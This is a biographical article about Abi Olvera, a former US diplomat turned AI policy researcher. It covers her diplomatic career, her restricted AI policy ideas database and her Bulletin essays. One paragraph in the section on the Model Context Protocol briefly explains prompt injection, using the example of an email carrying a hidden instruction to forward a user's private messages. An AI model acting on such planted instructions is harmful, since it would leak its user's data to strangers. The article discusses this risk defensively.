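# Abi Olvera: career in diplomacy, AI policy research and writing

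## Education and years as a US diplomat

Abi Olvera is a former US diplomat who now researches and writes about AI policy. She is Research Director at the Golden Gate Institute for AI. She also founded DC Abundance, a policy network in Washington, according to *Abi Olvera*, a biography from MATS, an AI safety research programme on whose board she sits. Readers of AI policy are most likely to know her from a database of policy proposals she compiled at the think tank Rethink Priorities, or from her essays about how far AI will change the world.

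Olvera's career began in the Foreign Service, the US diplomatic corps. Its officers work for the State Department and move to a new post every few years. Most join by passing a series of tests, but some students enter through the Thomas R. Pickering Fellowship, which pays for graduate study in return for a period of service as a diplomat (five years, in Olvera's case). The State Department funds the fellowship and a centre at Howard University manages it, according to a profile of a later winner in Binghamton University's *Foreign Service*.

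Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and tries to act on them. Michael Nielsen (2022), in notes on why he is not a member, describes this idea as the movement's foundation. Olvera has written for EA members since at least 2022, and in October 2026 she published an essay on how outsiders judge the movement.

### From Richmond to Yale

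Before becoming a diplomat, Olvera waited tables for six years at $2.13 an hour, the federal minimum wage for tipped workers. The figure comes from the Roots of Progress Institute's *Abi Olvera*, a 2026 profile she wrote in the first person. She also taught herself to fix computers and earned money doing it in college.

Olvera attended the University of Richmond, in Virginia. In *Around the Table with Abi Olvera* (2024), a short interview with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, she recalls choosing foreign affairs as her major only in her third year. She became a finalist for the fellowship that same year. She learned of the programme from a professor, who also coached her for an interview full of questions on world affairs. She was one of 20 winners nationwide.

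The fellowship offered to pay for study at any of 16 universities. Olvera applied to all 16 because she was afraid that none would take her, so each of her mentors had to send 16 letters of recommendation. Yale admitted her. Her July 2026 essay in her newsletter, *Positive Sum*, is titled "When I got into Yale, my family asked if I meant jail". She has also written a 120-page book on scholarship strategies for low-income students, which she drafted in a month by writing 1,200 words each weekday.

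Most of the details in this section come from Olvera's own statements. However, an undated University of Richmond alumni notice, *State Department honors alum's "outstanding" service*, confirms that Olvera majored in international studies, was in the class of 2012, and then went to Yale.

### Senegal, Egypt and Washington

Olvera entered the Foreign Service at 23, straight from her master's degree, while the average entrant is 32. Olvera and fellow diplomat Spokojny give both ages in their May 2022 essay, *U.S. EAs Should Consider Applying to Join U.S. Diplomacy*. Her biography in the essay lists posts in Senegal, Egypt and Washington. The Richmond notice also includes Nepal, between Yale and Senegal, without giving a reason for her time there, and Olvera's own list omits it.

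She worked on the economic track. In Cairo she dealt with Egyptian government officials on macroeconomic reform, banking, financial flows and entrepreneurship, according to the University of Richmond. The university wrote about her because the State Department had featured her among its Hispanic employees. Posting as abiolvera on the Effective Altruism Forum, she wrote that the work of her various offices included energy resilience, earthquake preparedness, social safety nets, and cooperation on science, technology and health. During these years she learned French, Arabic and Portuguese, in addition to her first language, Spanish.

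*I Was a Diplomat Where Being Gay Was a Crime* (2026), a much later essay by Olvera, gives the fullest picture of her daily life in the job. She writes that diplomats in Senegal and Egypt lived in a bubble of other diplomats, expatriates and locals who had spent time overseas. Both countries criminalise homosexuality, but at an embassy party a man could casually mention a date with another man. One friend, whose family did not know he was gay, told her after some months how much that had meant to him. She had not registered that he was trusting her with a secret that could have sent him to prison. Olvera herself was inside an embassy when a bomb in a backpack misfired.

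Sources differ on how long she served. Her biography at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank where she is an affiliate, gives "over seven years" and mentions work on China and emerging technology. Her later MATS biography gives over a decade, and her 2026 Roots of Progress Institute profile gives ten years. "Over seven" could include ten, but few people would describe a decade that way.

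None of the biographies gives the year Olvera joined or the year she left, but other dates allow a rough estimate. She belonged to the class of 2012, so if she began a two-year master's immediately, she would have joined in 2014, or in 2013 if the degree took one year. By May 2022 she was working at Rethink Priorities and at Guarding Against Pandemics, an advocacy group. If she left before starting those jobs, she would have served eight or nine years at most, which comfortably fits the lower figure. To serve a full decade, she would have had to stay until 2023 or 2024. The 2022 essay doesn't make clear whether she had left by then. It describes her co-author as "a former US diplomat" but says only that Olvera "served as" one, and in the comments below it she writes of "diplomats (like me)".

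### From poverty to AI and biotechnology

Olvera told CNAS that she started university and graduate school wanting to know why international poverty and inequality persist and grow, a question she still considered of the utmost importance in 2024. Volunteering and reading then gave her "a burning desire" to understand how AI and biotechnology were affecting the world's existing problems. Next she read about urban planning, and could not stop noticing how American streets encourage drivers to speed in ways that streets in other countries do not. These subjects led her to systems thinking and innovation policy, both of which she says made her better at difficult policy questions.

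Her account is more about curiosity than about the job. She does not name a posting, colleague or event at the State Department that turned her towards AI, although the technology work in her biographies makes some influence plausible. She had worried that having so many interests would keep her from specialising, and took comfort from reading that Albert Einstein and the astrophysicist Saul Perlmutter were serious musicians as well as scientists. She also did not claim to have planned any of this. Senior colleagues had told her that they rarely planned beyond choosing a next role that would help with the one after, and she passed this on as advice. The 2022 essay recommends diplomacy for much the same reasons.

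### The case for diplomacy

Olvera's co-author, Dan Spokojny, had served in Lithuania, Belarus, Pakistan and Washington, and by 2022 ran fp21, a think tank that works to reform how foreign policy is made. They addressed the essay to effective altruists who might want to influence government but had no access to it.

Olvera and Spokojny note that the United States spends over $1 trillion a year on national security and foreign policy, and that Foreign Service officers largely run its more than 250 embassies and consulates. Entry is unusually open, since the tests require no policy experience or particular degree, several judges score each candidate independently, and recommendations don't count. Only 2–3% of applicants pass. Rising to a senior rank takes 25 to 30 years, but Olvera and Spokojny argue that the career is worth starting even for someone who plans to leave after a few assignments,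 and they give four reasons.

The one they consider most important is a small chance, "maybe 1%", of having a large influence on policy early on. Most junior postings offer little influence, but an officer covering biosecurity in China when a crisis breaks out could shape a president's decisions. Because few people in the State Department worked on biosecurity, pandemics or AI, one more person who thought about the long term could also make a real difference. The odds improve after the first two assignments, which take four to five years, when officers gain more say over where they go and can take temporary posts at bodies such as the National Security Council.

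They also argue that nobody can fully learn from the outside how national security decisions are made, so people who hope to reform the system should spend some years in it. The job also teaches international affairs quickly. They put the chance of an early posting to China at about 15%, which comes with a year of full-time Mandarin training followed by two years in the country. Finally, an officer's State Department security clearance stays valid for two years after they leave. This matters because the first federal job is the hardest to get, since the hiring office has to sponsor a clearance and wait for it.

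The 1% and the 15% are guesses by the authors, who give no data or calculation for either and appropriately mark them as rough with "maybe" and a tilde. If 2–3% of applicants get in and 1% of those have a large early influence, an average applicant's chance of having that influence is between one in 5,000 and one in 3,300. A well-prepared candidate would have better odds, and taking the test is a small commitment, so the advice to apply can still be sound. But the case for applying has to rest mostly on the skills and the credential, which nearly every officer gets, and much less on the crisis in China.

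The essay describes the drawbacks of a diplomatic career. The first four years involve little policymaking, and every officer must spend one or two years on consular work, issuing visas and helping Americans abroad. Whether an officer is posted to a country of little geopolitical importance depends partly on luck. Spouses struggle to keep their careers going, and unmarried partners get almost no support from the embassy. A memorial at the State Department's main entrance lists 321 diplomats who died on the job. The essay also concedes that inside the bureaucracy "who you know still trumps the best available evidence in most cases", which is in slight tension with its praise for an entrance process that ignores connections. Olvera told CNAS that her own path had depended on mentors at every step. She entered the service through a fellowship rather than the open competition, and the essay recommends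 such fellowships to students as well.

### Objections and replies

Forum readers questioned several of these points. One doubted the crisis scenario, suggesting that senior officials push junior staff aside once an issue reaches the president. Someone replied that this is generally right, but that a person's authority also depends on how many others claim expertise. Someone who has worked for years on a neglected subject becomes valuable when it suddenly becomes urgent. This reasonable explanation accounts for the emphasis on neglected fields, but it doesn't support the 1% figure.

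Another reader asked how easily anyone could bring long-term thinking into an institution that rewards short-term results. Olvera agreed that the pressure exists, especially in offices that handle fast-moving relations with other governments. She thought the State Department suffered less from it than other departments, because most of its work is not partisan and does not follow the election cycle. She said long-term thinking is found in the technical offices, where members of the Civil Service, the department's US-based staff, may stay for decades. Foreign Service officers hold each position for one to three years. Her reply seems to weaken the essay's case somewhat, since the essay tells people to join the Foreign Service but she places the best conditions for long-term work in the Civil Service.

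A more personal objection was that diplomats may have to act against their conscience without speaking out in public. They may have to promote meat exports, side with a brutal government for strategic reasons, or tell a country that badly needs aid that its funding will be cut. Olvera replied that the department warns recruits about this during induction. She thought officers could mostly avoid it by choosing assignments whose mission they support, and that this was easier on the economic track. She also pointed out that a diplomat who announces an aid cut has probably fought it inside the government for months, and may then look for other kinds of funding.

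She also acknowledged that the risk is highest in the first four years, when officers have little control over where they go. This matters a lot for the essay's intended reader, because someone who plans to leave after two assignments would spend nearly their whole career in that period, and a Pickering fellow must serve five years.

The hardest challenge came from a commenter who noted that the best option open to a person can be a hundred times better than a pretty good one, and asked why diplomacy was better than other routes into policy, running effective altruist organisations, or researching which global problems deserve priority. The commenter also asked for an expected value calculation, which multiplies the chance of each outcome by how much good it would do, because the essay claimed high expected value in a heading but never calculated it.

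Olvera responded by narrowing the claim, saying that the Foreign Service suits people who are struggling to move into policy from other fields. Those with an established policy career and a clear plan may, in her view, find it too open-ended, and a specialist researcher would do better in an expert role elsewhere in government. She still advised people considering non-government jobs to apply if bureaucracy and constant moves did not put them off. She estimated that one or two more effective altruism enthusiasts would double the number in the service.

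An earlier forum post had valued the acceleration of China's growth after 1977 at $14 trillion. It argued that if fifty years of economics had raised the chance of China's reforms by four percentage points, the profession would have done more good than a well-tested anti-poverty programme. Olvera drew an analogy with diplomacy, suggesting that diplomats do similar work to economists and political advisers, so their benefits might also be massive but difficult to quantify. The comparison shows how a small shift in a large decision could be worth a lot, but it credits a whole profession over half a century and does not show that one junior officer can produce such a shift.

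Her better evidence was what former officers go on to do. She listed strategy jobs at large technology companies, jobs at think tanks, and professorships, and she knew of two former officers who had won political office. These are only cases she knew about, and she did not count the officers who left and did nothing similar, but they make it believable that a few years of diplomacy can lead to other careers. Olvera's own move to Rethink Priorities was another example.

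## Rethink Priorities and the AI policy ideas database

By May 2022, Olvera had joined two organisations, Guarding Against Pandemics and Rethink Priorities. *Let's get serious about preventing the next pandemic*, an article from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes Guarding Against Pandemics as an effort to lobby the US government for $30 billion in pandemic funding. Her title, duties and dates there do not seem to be public. Her work at Rethink Priorities is much better documented.

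Rethink Priorities, founded in 2018, looks for neglected ways of doing good in areas including animal welfare, global health and AI. It was growing fast when Olvera arrived. Rethink Priorities (2022) expected to hire 32 people that year, which would bring its permanent staff to 58.

### Fellow, contractor and board member

Olvera, who was not one of those 32, was a Policy Fellow, and by June 2023 she had become a contractor and affiliate of the AI Governance and Strategy team. She may have been one of 13 unnamed fellows whom Rethink Priorities also took on in 2022 so that they could build skills and find out whether the work suited them. Public sources do not give the start date of her fellowship or the end date of her contract.

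Olvera also joined the Rethink Priorities board, most likely in 2023. ProPublica's *Rethink Priorities*, a collection of the charity's tax filings, lists her as secretary and a director that year but not in 2022. The 2023 filing reports $10,698 in pay for her, while most outside directors received nothing. It gives no reason, but she was also a contractor that year, so the money may have been for her work on the database. Rethink Priorities still lists her as a board member, though someone else is now secretary.

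*Announcing the AIPolicyIdeas.com Database* is the only publication on the think tank's website that carries her name. Much of the team's work was not public, so publications are a poor measure of what she did there.

The team worked on AI governance, meaning the laws, policies, standards and institutions that shape how AI is built and used. Its aim was to reduce catastrophic risk, the risk of an event that would kill or harm people on a global scale. In June 2023 it had 11 staff and four areas of work:

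- **Compute governance** dealt with the chips and computing power behind advanced AI. One researcher was studying how many restricted chips China could make or smuggle.
- **China** covered relations with the West over AI, as well as AI development inside the country.
- **Lab governance** produced safety recommendations for the companies building the most advanced systems.
- **US regulations** mainly meant advising think tanks and government bodies that already had influence in Washington. The database belonged here.

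Most of these areas had existed for only a few months. The team had decided to pay more attention to domestic regulation than it had in 2022, because government and public concern about AI had grown faster than it expected. It also wanted more concrete proposals. Olvera had already been collecting such proposals since mid-2022, so her project suited the team's new direction.

### Collecting 443 ideas

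The database addressed the difficulty of finding out what others had already proposed in AI governance. People in the field had plenty of policy ideas, but these were scattered across reports, conversations and private Google Docs, where newcomers and people preparing to meet a government agency could not easily find them.

The fullest description of the project is a Q&A that survives as an archived copy on a third-party site. In it, Olvera says she gathered the first 443 ideas between mid-2022 and early 2023. She began with Rethink Priorities' existing lists, then asked the owners of other lists for permission to share theirs. As she asked for feedback, she learned of more private lists, and some people sent her individual ideas.

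Her two largest sources were a Rethink Priorities survey on intermediate goals in AI governance and an exchange with Global Catastrophic Risk Policy (GCR Policy), a group that works on AI and other global catastrophic risks. GCR Policy's own collection, *Policy ideas database* (2022), drew on research into existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The two projects copied AI ideas from each other.

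Olvera added an idea from a new list only if the database did not already contain it. She made an exception for some overlapping entries from the exchange with GCR Policy that differed in wording, source or details, so the database had somewhat fewer than 443 distinct proposals.

She favoured US policies that a government could feasibly adopt within about five to ten years. Because the lists came from people already in the field, she accepted most of the ideas on them and left out only highly experimental ones that read more like imagined scenarios. This low bar made the database more a record of what one community was discussing than a selection of its best proposals.

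When a private document and a public report contained much the same idea, Olvera cited the public report. This protected the private document and gave users a source they could cite themselves. As a result, the source shown for an idea was not always where she had found it, although Rethink Priorities kept a record of the original lists.

### Finding an idea

Each entry in the database could include a source, a topic, the relevant US agencies, comments and four ratings. Olvera suggested that researchers and people working directly on policy use the database in different ways.

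The database had a ready-made view for researchers, showing ideas with medium to high expected impact and feasibility but lower specificity or confidence. These ideas looked promising, but nobody had yet worked them out in detail or examined them closely. A researcher who chose one could ask Olvera to add their name to the "Person Researching or Familiar With" column so that others interested in the idea could contact them.

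Policy teams could filter the list by agency before a meeting, or read through it when setting priorities for the next quarter or year. They could also add their names to an idea they wanted someone to research. Some entries had no agency or topic listed, so filtering by agency would miss them.

One reader of the announcement compared the project to the work of PCAP, a climate group that had drawn up measures a new US president could take without Congress. The reader imagined political leaders looking for something to do immediately after an AI accident. The reader said they did not know whether PCAP's plans had worked.

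The comparison is a good argument for having proposals ready before a crisis, but the database was only a first step. The form for new entries, Rethink Priorities' *Submit an Idea to AIPolicyIdeas.com*, includes an optional description of two to four sentences. An official in a hurry would need a draft order or a costed plan, and such a short entry could at most point to one.

### The four ratings

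Olvera used a five-point scale for the ratings: Very Low, Low, Medium, High and Very High.

- **Impact** was the expected size of the policy's effect.
- **Confidence in the impact rating** was how likely that rating was to be about right. A rating based on clear evidence would score high, and a wild guess would score low.
- **Feasibility** was how far a government could put the idea into practice effectively.
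- **Specificity** was how clear and precise the proposal was as written.

The submission form differs slightly from this scheme. Its specificity scale has only four options, and the lowest is for a broad policy goal with no specific proposal.

Some ratings came from the person who proposed the idea, some from GCR Policy's evaluators, and others from Olvera, who in some cases guessed what the author would have said. She tried to roughly follow GCR Policy's method, but she used "confidence" to mean confidence that the impact rating was accurate, while in GCR Policy's written criteria it mostly meant confidence that the idea was good.

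Suppose someone proposes that a federal agency print a sentence about AI safety on its letterhead, and an assessor rates the impact as Very Low. If the assessor is almost certain of that rating, the confidence score is Very High under Olvera's definition. Under GCR Policy's stated definition, it is Low or Very Low, because the assessor has little confidence that the idea is any good. If the assessor were only guessing at the impact, Olvera's score would drop to Low, while GCR Policy's would barely change.

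Olvera's definition is more useful for planning research. It distinguishes ideas that people have good reason to think are weak from ideas that nobody has examined, whereas GCR Policy's definition gives both a low score. Mixing the two definitions could also mislead users about what the researchers think. If an assessor was sure that a proposal would have a medium impact, GCR Policy's definition might still give it only medium confidence, making the proposal look like an open question.

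The problem may have been smaller in practice. Olvera noticed that GCR Policy had given high confidence scores to some ideas it rated as low impact, which suggests that its evaluators sometimes used "confidence" as she did. But this also meant that users could not tell which meaning applied to a particular score. She added a column that let users filter out GCR Policy's ideas, which solved the problem, but using the filter hid one of her two largest sources.

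GCR Policy and Olvera also defined feasibility differently. GCR Policy included the risk of something going wrong during implementation and whether other countries could copy the policy. Olvera generally left out both, since she regarded implementation risk as part of impact. She expected the difference to have little effect on most scores.

### Limits of the ratings

Olvera acknowledged that the assessors had made most of the ratings quickly, without expertise or careful analysis. Amanda El-Dakhakhni, a senior research manager who had worked in the Senate and the White House, guided the project, and many colleagues commented on it. But Olvera alone made most of the decisions about what to include and how to rate it, and nobody reviewed those decisions.

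This is a reasonable compromise for a tool meant to help people decide what to read first. Reviewing 443 ideas properly would have taken far longer, and users who found a promising entry could go on to the source. However, a High rating is not necessarily the view of Rethink Priorities or of experts in general. Olvera warned users that including an idea did not mean that she, Rethink Priorities or even the original source supported it.

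A more serious weakness is the lack of a column for possible harms. Olvera acknowledged that some of the ideas might have negative expected impact, but the lowest impact rating was Very Low, so a policy that would make AI more dangerous could receive the same score as a harmless but pointless one. This matters most for someone who filters by agency just before a meeting, because that person has the least time to investigate what might go wrong. Olvera told users to do their own research first, especially where the impact was uncertain.

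The feasibility ratings probably became outdated fastest. Olvera collected the ideas while political interest in AI was rising sharply, and by June 2023 her team thought major domestic policy was more achievable than it had before. An idea that seemed unrealistic in mid-2022 might have deserved a higher rating a year later.

### Why the database was not public

People had to apply for access to the database. Olvera gave priority to staff at institutions focused on existential risk from AI or on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. She also admitted some independent researchers whom she and her colleagues trusted.

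Contributors could further restrict who could see their ideas. An idea marked public could also appear on GCR Policy's open website. A semi-public idea went into Olvera's database and GCR Policy's restricted collection, which about 20 people could see. Only the Rethink Priorities team and fewer than ten other people working on AI policy could see a private idea.

When a reader asked why the whole database was not public, Olvera replied that GCR Policy already had a strong public database, which she had strengthened by sending it publicly available ideas. Her own database was for ideas "that aren't ready for prime-time", which their authors would not have shared if everyone could read them. She had reviewed many Google Docs that few people had seen before, so she thought the restricted database widened access to them.

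This is a convincing defence of keeping unpublished ideas private, since they would otherwise often have stayed in someone's own files. It is less convincing for ideas taken from public reports. Only those rated high for impact and confidence, and at least medium for feasibility and specificity, could go into GCR Policy's public database. People had to apply to see the rest, even though anyone could read the original reports. GCR Policy's collection was not fully open either, as readers had to contact the group to see all of it.

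The archived questions and answers give further reasons, which Olvera did not mention in her reply. She was concerned about privacy, public relations and the spread of potentially dangerous information. She also worried that people might misunderstand the ideas, or act on some that had little support among those working on AI governance. Users were not to describe the contents in detail in the mainstream media or cite an idea's inclusion as evidence of support for it.

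Those are fair concerns about a list that included half-formed and possibly harmful proposals. But secrecy also limited outside criticism, because the people allowed to read the ideas came largely from the community that had supplied them. Outsiders would have been well placed to spot harms that the database had no column for. Publishing the ideas that already had public sources, with their ratings, would have invited some of that criticism without exposing anyone's private notes.

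### What became of it

Rethink Priorities announced the database around the middle of 2023. It was still in development in June. Olvera planned to keep adding ideas from similar sources and from the submission form.

There is no public account of whether she did. Nor is there a count of users, a later total of ideas, a notice of closure or a known case of a government adopting a policy because someone found it in the database. The database's influence is unknown, because a restricted database could have been useful without leaving such evidence, particularly if people used it to prepare for private meetings.

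In April 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, released a database of recommendations sent to the Trump administration for its AI Action Plan. Unlike the Rethink Priorities database, it was public. IFP (2025) presents it as a way to speed up the search for good policy ideas, which was also Olvera's purpose, though nothing links the two projects. According to Digital Government Hub's *AI Action Plan Database* (2025), it contains over 4,700 recommendations, which AI extracted from 10,068 public submissions and sorted by topic, type of organisation and government agency.

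That is more than ten times as many as Olvera began with, and anyone can check them against the submissions. It is the better tool for finding out what organisations are openly asking for. But it contains only what people were willing to tell the government in public, so it does not replace the part of Olvera's collection that came from private documents.

### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

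Rethink Priorities later launched a separate think tank for this work, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The launch was probably in late 2023, since IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* mentions publications planned for 2024. IAPS began with teams for AI regulation, compute governance, and international governance and China, which closely match three of the four areas the Rethink Priorities team had worked on in June 2023. Most of that team's researchers also have profiles on the IAPS website, so IAPS appears to be the same group under a new name.

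Rethink Priorities is the fiscal sponsor of IAPS, which means that IAPS is a project housed within an established charity, not a separate charity. Rethink Priorities runs the institute's operations, and IAPS answers to the Rethink Priorities board. IAPS accepts funding only from non-profit organisations and individual donors, not from companies.

Olvera's IAPS profile lists no dates or duties for her role as an affiliate. She was already an affiliate of the Rethink Priorities team in June 2023, so the position may have carried over. IAPS last changed the profile in April 2025, but its team page still included her photograph after an update in April 2026. Her responsibility as a Rethink Priorities board member is more definite, since she helps oversee the institute.

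## Council on Strategic Risks and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

By April 2024 Olvera also had a position at the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank that studies threats to international security. By autumn she was writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the magazine that sets the Doomsday Clock. Her Bulletin articles were for a general audience, unlike the database she had built at Rethink Priorities, which few people could read.

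### Fellow at the Council

CNAS introduced Olvera in its April 2024 interview as a non-resident fellow at the Council. Non-resident fellows are not regular staff and usually write or advise part-time. One of her subjects was how risks from AI, biology and computer security combine. For example, AI might help someone plan a biological attack, or a hacker might break into a laboratory's systems. The other was detecting outbreaks and biological attacks before many people fall ill, for instance by testing sewage for unfamiliar viruses. Both subjects fit her earlier work at Guarding Against Pandemics, and she returned to AI and biological attacks in her 2026 essays.

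Her IAPS profile, written no later than April 2025, lists her as a senior fellow at the Council, so she had the new title within about a year of the interview. Her MATS biography includes her current job at the Golden Gate Institute for AI but not the Council, so she may have left since.

None of these biographies lists anything she published for the Council, so it is unclear what she produced there. The director of the Council's Converging Risks Lab leads work on AI and national security, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Director, Converging Risks Lab*. Olvera's subjects would have suited the lab, but her biographies do not mention it.

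### The Bulletin fellowship

In November 2023, the Bulletin advertised for three editorial fellows, one each on AI, nuclear risk, and biosafety and biosecurity. It wanted people with significant experience and a record of good published work, and hoped to publish a wider range of viewpoints and backgrounds. According to *Become a 2024 Bulletin Editorial Fellow* (Spinazze, 2023), fellows would work with a designated editor and write four pieces a year for $750 each. The total of $3,000 a year made the fellowship a sideline. It lasted one year, and the Bulletin could renew it.

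Olvera probably joined in the round that closed to applications on 22 December 2023, since the Bulletin was publishing her work by October 2024. She was still a fellow on 1 January 2026, when a newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) listed her as a fellow and another contributor as a former fellow. If she started in 2024, the Bulletin must have renewed her fellowship at least once.

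Her IAPS profile describes her as the fellow on AI, while her MATS biography uses "disruptive technologies". This was probably a new label for the same job, since the Bulletin treats AI as one of several disruptive technologies. Its next call for fellows, *Apply to be a 2026 Bulletin Editorial Fellow* (Mecklin, 2026), combined the two as "disruptive technology/AI". The call was published in August 2026, and the Bulletin planned to announce the new fellows in September. It may have been looking for Olvera's successor or for a second person in the same field. Her latest known article for the magazine is from December 2025.

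### Democracy and the black box

"Don't panic: AI can strengthen democracy too" came out in October 2024, shortly before the US presidential election. Olvera opens with a family story from Colombia in the 1940s. A neighbour woke Carlos Restrepo in the middle of the night and told him to flee because people in his town wanted to kill him for his politics. The country was at the start of a civil war between its Conservative and Liberal parties.

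Olvera blames the intensity of that rivalry partly on a winner-take-all political system, which helped turn whole cities and regions into one party's territory. Restrepo's granddaughter, Phelosha Collaros, now works to reduce political polarisation and sees parallels with the United States. In the opening of *Don't panic* (2024), which Northeastern University reposted, she says Colombians of her grandfather's time had no common facts or national identity. Rival media outlets described different realities and presented the other side as evil.

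The story is a good warning about what can happen when political opponents stop agreeing on basic facts. It also supports the reassuring half of the title, since Colombia split this way long before AI existed. But it can't show that AI would have helped, so the case that AI strengthens democracy needs other evidence.

"Why nobody can see inside AI's black box" followed, probably in January 2025, since the Bulletin's artificial intelligence page lists it just above a series of policy memos to Donald Trump and a round-up of the best multimedia stories of 2024. A black box is a system with observable inputs and outputs but hidden inner workings. Judging by its title, the article seems to explain a technology more than argue for a policy.

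### How the Model Context Protocol works

Olvera's article of 24 September 2025, *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world*, is also mainly explanatory. Olvera asks what happens when a tool built for a small job becomes standard across an industry.

She starts with her own test of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. While working on a research paper, she asked it to go through hundreds of emails and build a spreadsheet of recent Nobel Prize winners. Claude produced the spreadsheet and corrected some, but not all, of its own errors. She then asked it to schedule a dinner with colleagues, and it got the start time wrong twice.

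To do either task, an assistant needs a connection to other software. Most online services have an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that other programs can use, but each service designs its own. Developers therefore used to write a separate connection for each combination of AI product and service. With ten AI products and twenty services, that could mean 200 connections.

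The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared format for these connections. A developer writes a small program, called a server, for each service. The server gives the AI system a list of possible actions, such as sending an email, and describes what each one does and what information it needs. When a user asks for something, the AI model chooses an action from the list and fills in the details. The server then sends the request to the service in the form its API requires and returns the result. In the example above, developers would have to make each of the ten products and twenty services compatible only once, reducing 200 pieces of work to 30.

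Olvera describes this as AI reading each service's documentation and translating it. This simplification is helpful, but it makes the process sound more automatic than it is, because someone still has to write the server.

Anthropic launched the protocol in November 2024, originally to let Claude's desktop app use simple tools and the files on a person's own computer. It made the protocol open source, so anyone could use and adapt it. Olvera attributes that decision partly to David Soria Parra, an Anthropic engineer with long experience of open-source projects. OpenAI adopted the protocol, and Microsoft decided to build it into Windows. By September 2025 there were hundreds of servers, for products ranging from smart home devices to cybersecurity tools. Claude could use the protocol to answer email, edit spreadsheets and work with the payment company Stripe.

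Some people were trying to use the protocol for jobs it could not do. Samuel Colvin, one of the volunteers who maintain its Python components, told Olvera that one AI agent could use it to ask another to complete a task. But it did not support a chain in which each agent finishes its part and hands the work to the next.

### Weaknesses in the protocol

The first weakness Olvera names is authentication, which checks that whoever requests access to an account has a right to it. Developers added authentication only after the protocol launched, and many servers were slow to adopt it. Colvin admitted that "we could have been more deliberate" about the design. But he thought it unreasonable to treat a company's delay of a few weeks or months as a serious problem, since the protocol was developing much faster than most.

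He is probably right about the speed, but speed is also part of the problem. A slow-moving standard has few users while its developers fix its early faults, but this one already had many, and their data was at risk until the faults were fixed.

It can also be hard to tell who was responsible for an action. Companies usually give an automated program its own account, and the program does the same thing every day, but an AI agent decides which systems to use depending on the task. If an agent deletes a customer's record, the company has to work out whether an employee asked for that or the agent chose to do it. Jason Keirstead of Simbian, a cybersecurity company, imagined a firm with 100,000 employees whose AI tools were all connecting to many systems at once. He called the likely result "a total disaster" for tracing identities.

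Olvera's third concern is privacy. When she let Claude read her email, the text went into its context window, the working memory a model uses to answer a request. She warns that the AI provider might see personal information there. If the provider also used that information for training, it could accidentally appear in answers to other people.

These privacy risks depend mostly on what a provider stores and uses for training, and they also exist when someone pastes an email into a chatbot without the protocol. But the protocol greatly increases the amount of data involved, because a connected assistant can read hundreds of emails, including some its user has forgotten, while someone who pastes in a single email knows what it contains.

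Miranda Bogen, who studies automated decisions at the Center for Democracy and Technology, gave Olvera an example of how connected data could lead to discrimination. If a person asked an assistant which homes they could probably afford, it could combine their financial records with local property data and make assumptions about what counts as a good neighbourhood. Some of those assumptions could be stereotypes that are illegal to use in housing decisions. An AI system could make the same mistake without the protocol, but Bogen also worried that people overseeing AI often cannot see which systems are interacting, and that more connections would make these interactions harder to see.

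The article leaves out prompt injection, one of the protocol's most serious risks. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. For example, an email could contain an instruction to forward the user's private messages to a stranger. Better authentication would not prevent this, because the assistant has permission to read and send the user's email. The danger comes from letting the same assistant read messages from strangers and act on the user's behalf, which the protocol makes easy.

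Olvera's evidence is her own test and interviews with these three people. She reports no breach and no figures on how often the weaknesses cause harm, so the article shows that they are plausible but not how much they matter in practice. Colvin's admission about authentication is particularly convincing because he helps maintain the protocol and had a reason to defend it. Keirstead's company sells security products, which gives him a reason to stress the dangers, but his point about tracing follows from how AI agents work.

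### Possible fixes

Keirstead suggested that companies keep a list of approved servers, monitor their networks, and place security tools between AI agents and the systems they use. Google, Microsoft and independent developers were also working together on new authentication standards. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose members include Microsoft and Anthropic, was developing broader technical standards and advice.

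A reader, Dean Webb, proposed giving an agent permission for a single operation and withdrawing it as soon as the agent finishes. If the agent took too long or tried to do something else, the system would raise an alarm and contain it. This is a good idea because it would limit the damage from a hijacked agent or an honest mistake, and the record of each permission would help with Keirstead's tracing problem. But it would be less convenient, and a person who has to approve every step may soon start approving them without looking.

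The protocol could also improve security. Large companies often use dozens of security tools that cannot easily exchange information, and Keirstead expected a common format to help AI agents coordinate them. Olvera therefore does not argue against using the protocol, but she wants developers to build safeguards that preserve both innovation and trust. She leaves that work to companies and open-source volunteers and does not propose a law or a task for a government agency, although her database had consisted mostly of such proposals.

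The article ends with a note that it does not represent the views of the US government. Serving officials commonly add such a note, but former officials sometimes do too. The note is therefore weak evidence that Olvera was still formally employed by the State Department in September 2025, perhaps on leave, particularly since the disclaimer in her CNAS interview the year before mentioned only the Council. If she was still employed there, that would help explain why her later biographies credit her with ten years or more as a diplomat.

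### A call for broader research

The Bulletin's December 2025 magazine carried Olvera's essay "Decisions about AI will last decades. Researchers need better frameworks". In it, she argues for a policy change in how people study AI, not in how governments regulate it. Goudarzi (2025), in *Introduction*, describes the essay as a call for more diversified research into AI's risks and benefits.

Olvera starts from the premise that "no one is certain how AI might ultimately influence the world". As the Bulletin's newsletter summarises the rest of her argument, leaders are now making choices about AI governance and research priorities that could set a course for generations, so experts from many fields need to work together rigorously while those choices are still open.

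Goudarzi, the magazine's disruptive technologies editor, places the essay within a wider disagreement over whether AI will soon match human thinking. Some people expect it to, while others believe that current methods cannot reach that level and that the excitement distracts from harm AI is already doing. In the same issue, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge writes that experts are nowhere near a consensus about the next decade.

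This uncertainty is a good reason to fund several kinds of research, since a programme built around one forecast would be of little use if that forecast proved wrong. The urgency depends on a separate claim, that early decisions about AI are hard to reverse. The Model Context Protocol gives that claim some support. Companies across the industry adopted it before its authentication system was ready, and it took a long time to persuade them all to update their servers. But they could still update them, so an early choice can be slow to change without lasting for generations. Olvera's argument is strongest for decisions that are harder to revise than a software standard, such as those about laws, treaties and institutions.

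## Golden Gate Institute for AI and the essays of 2026

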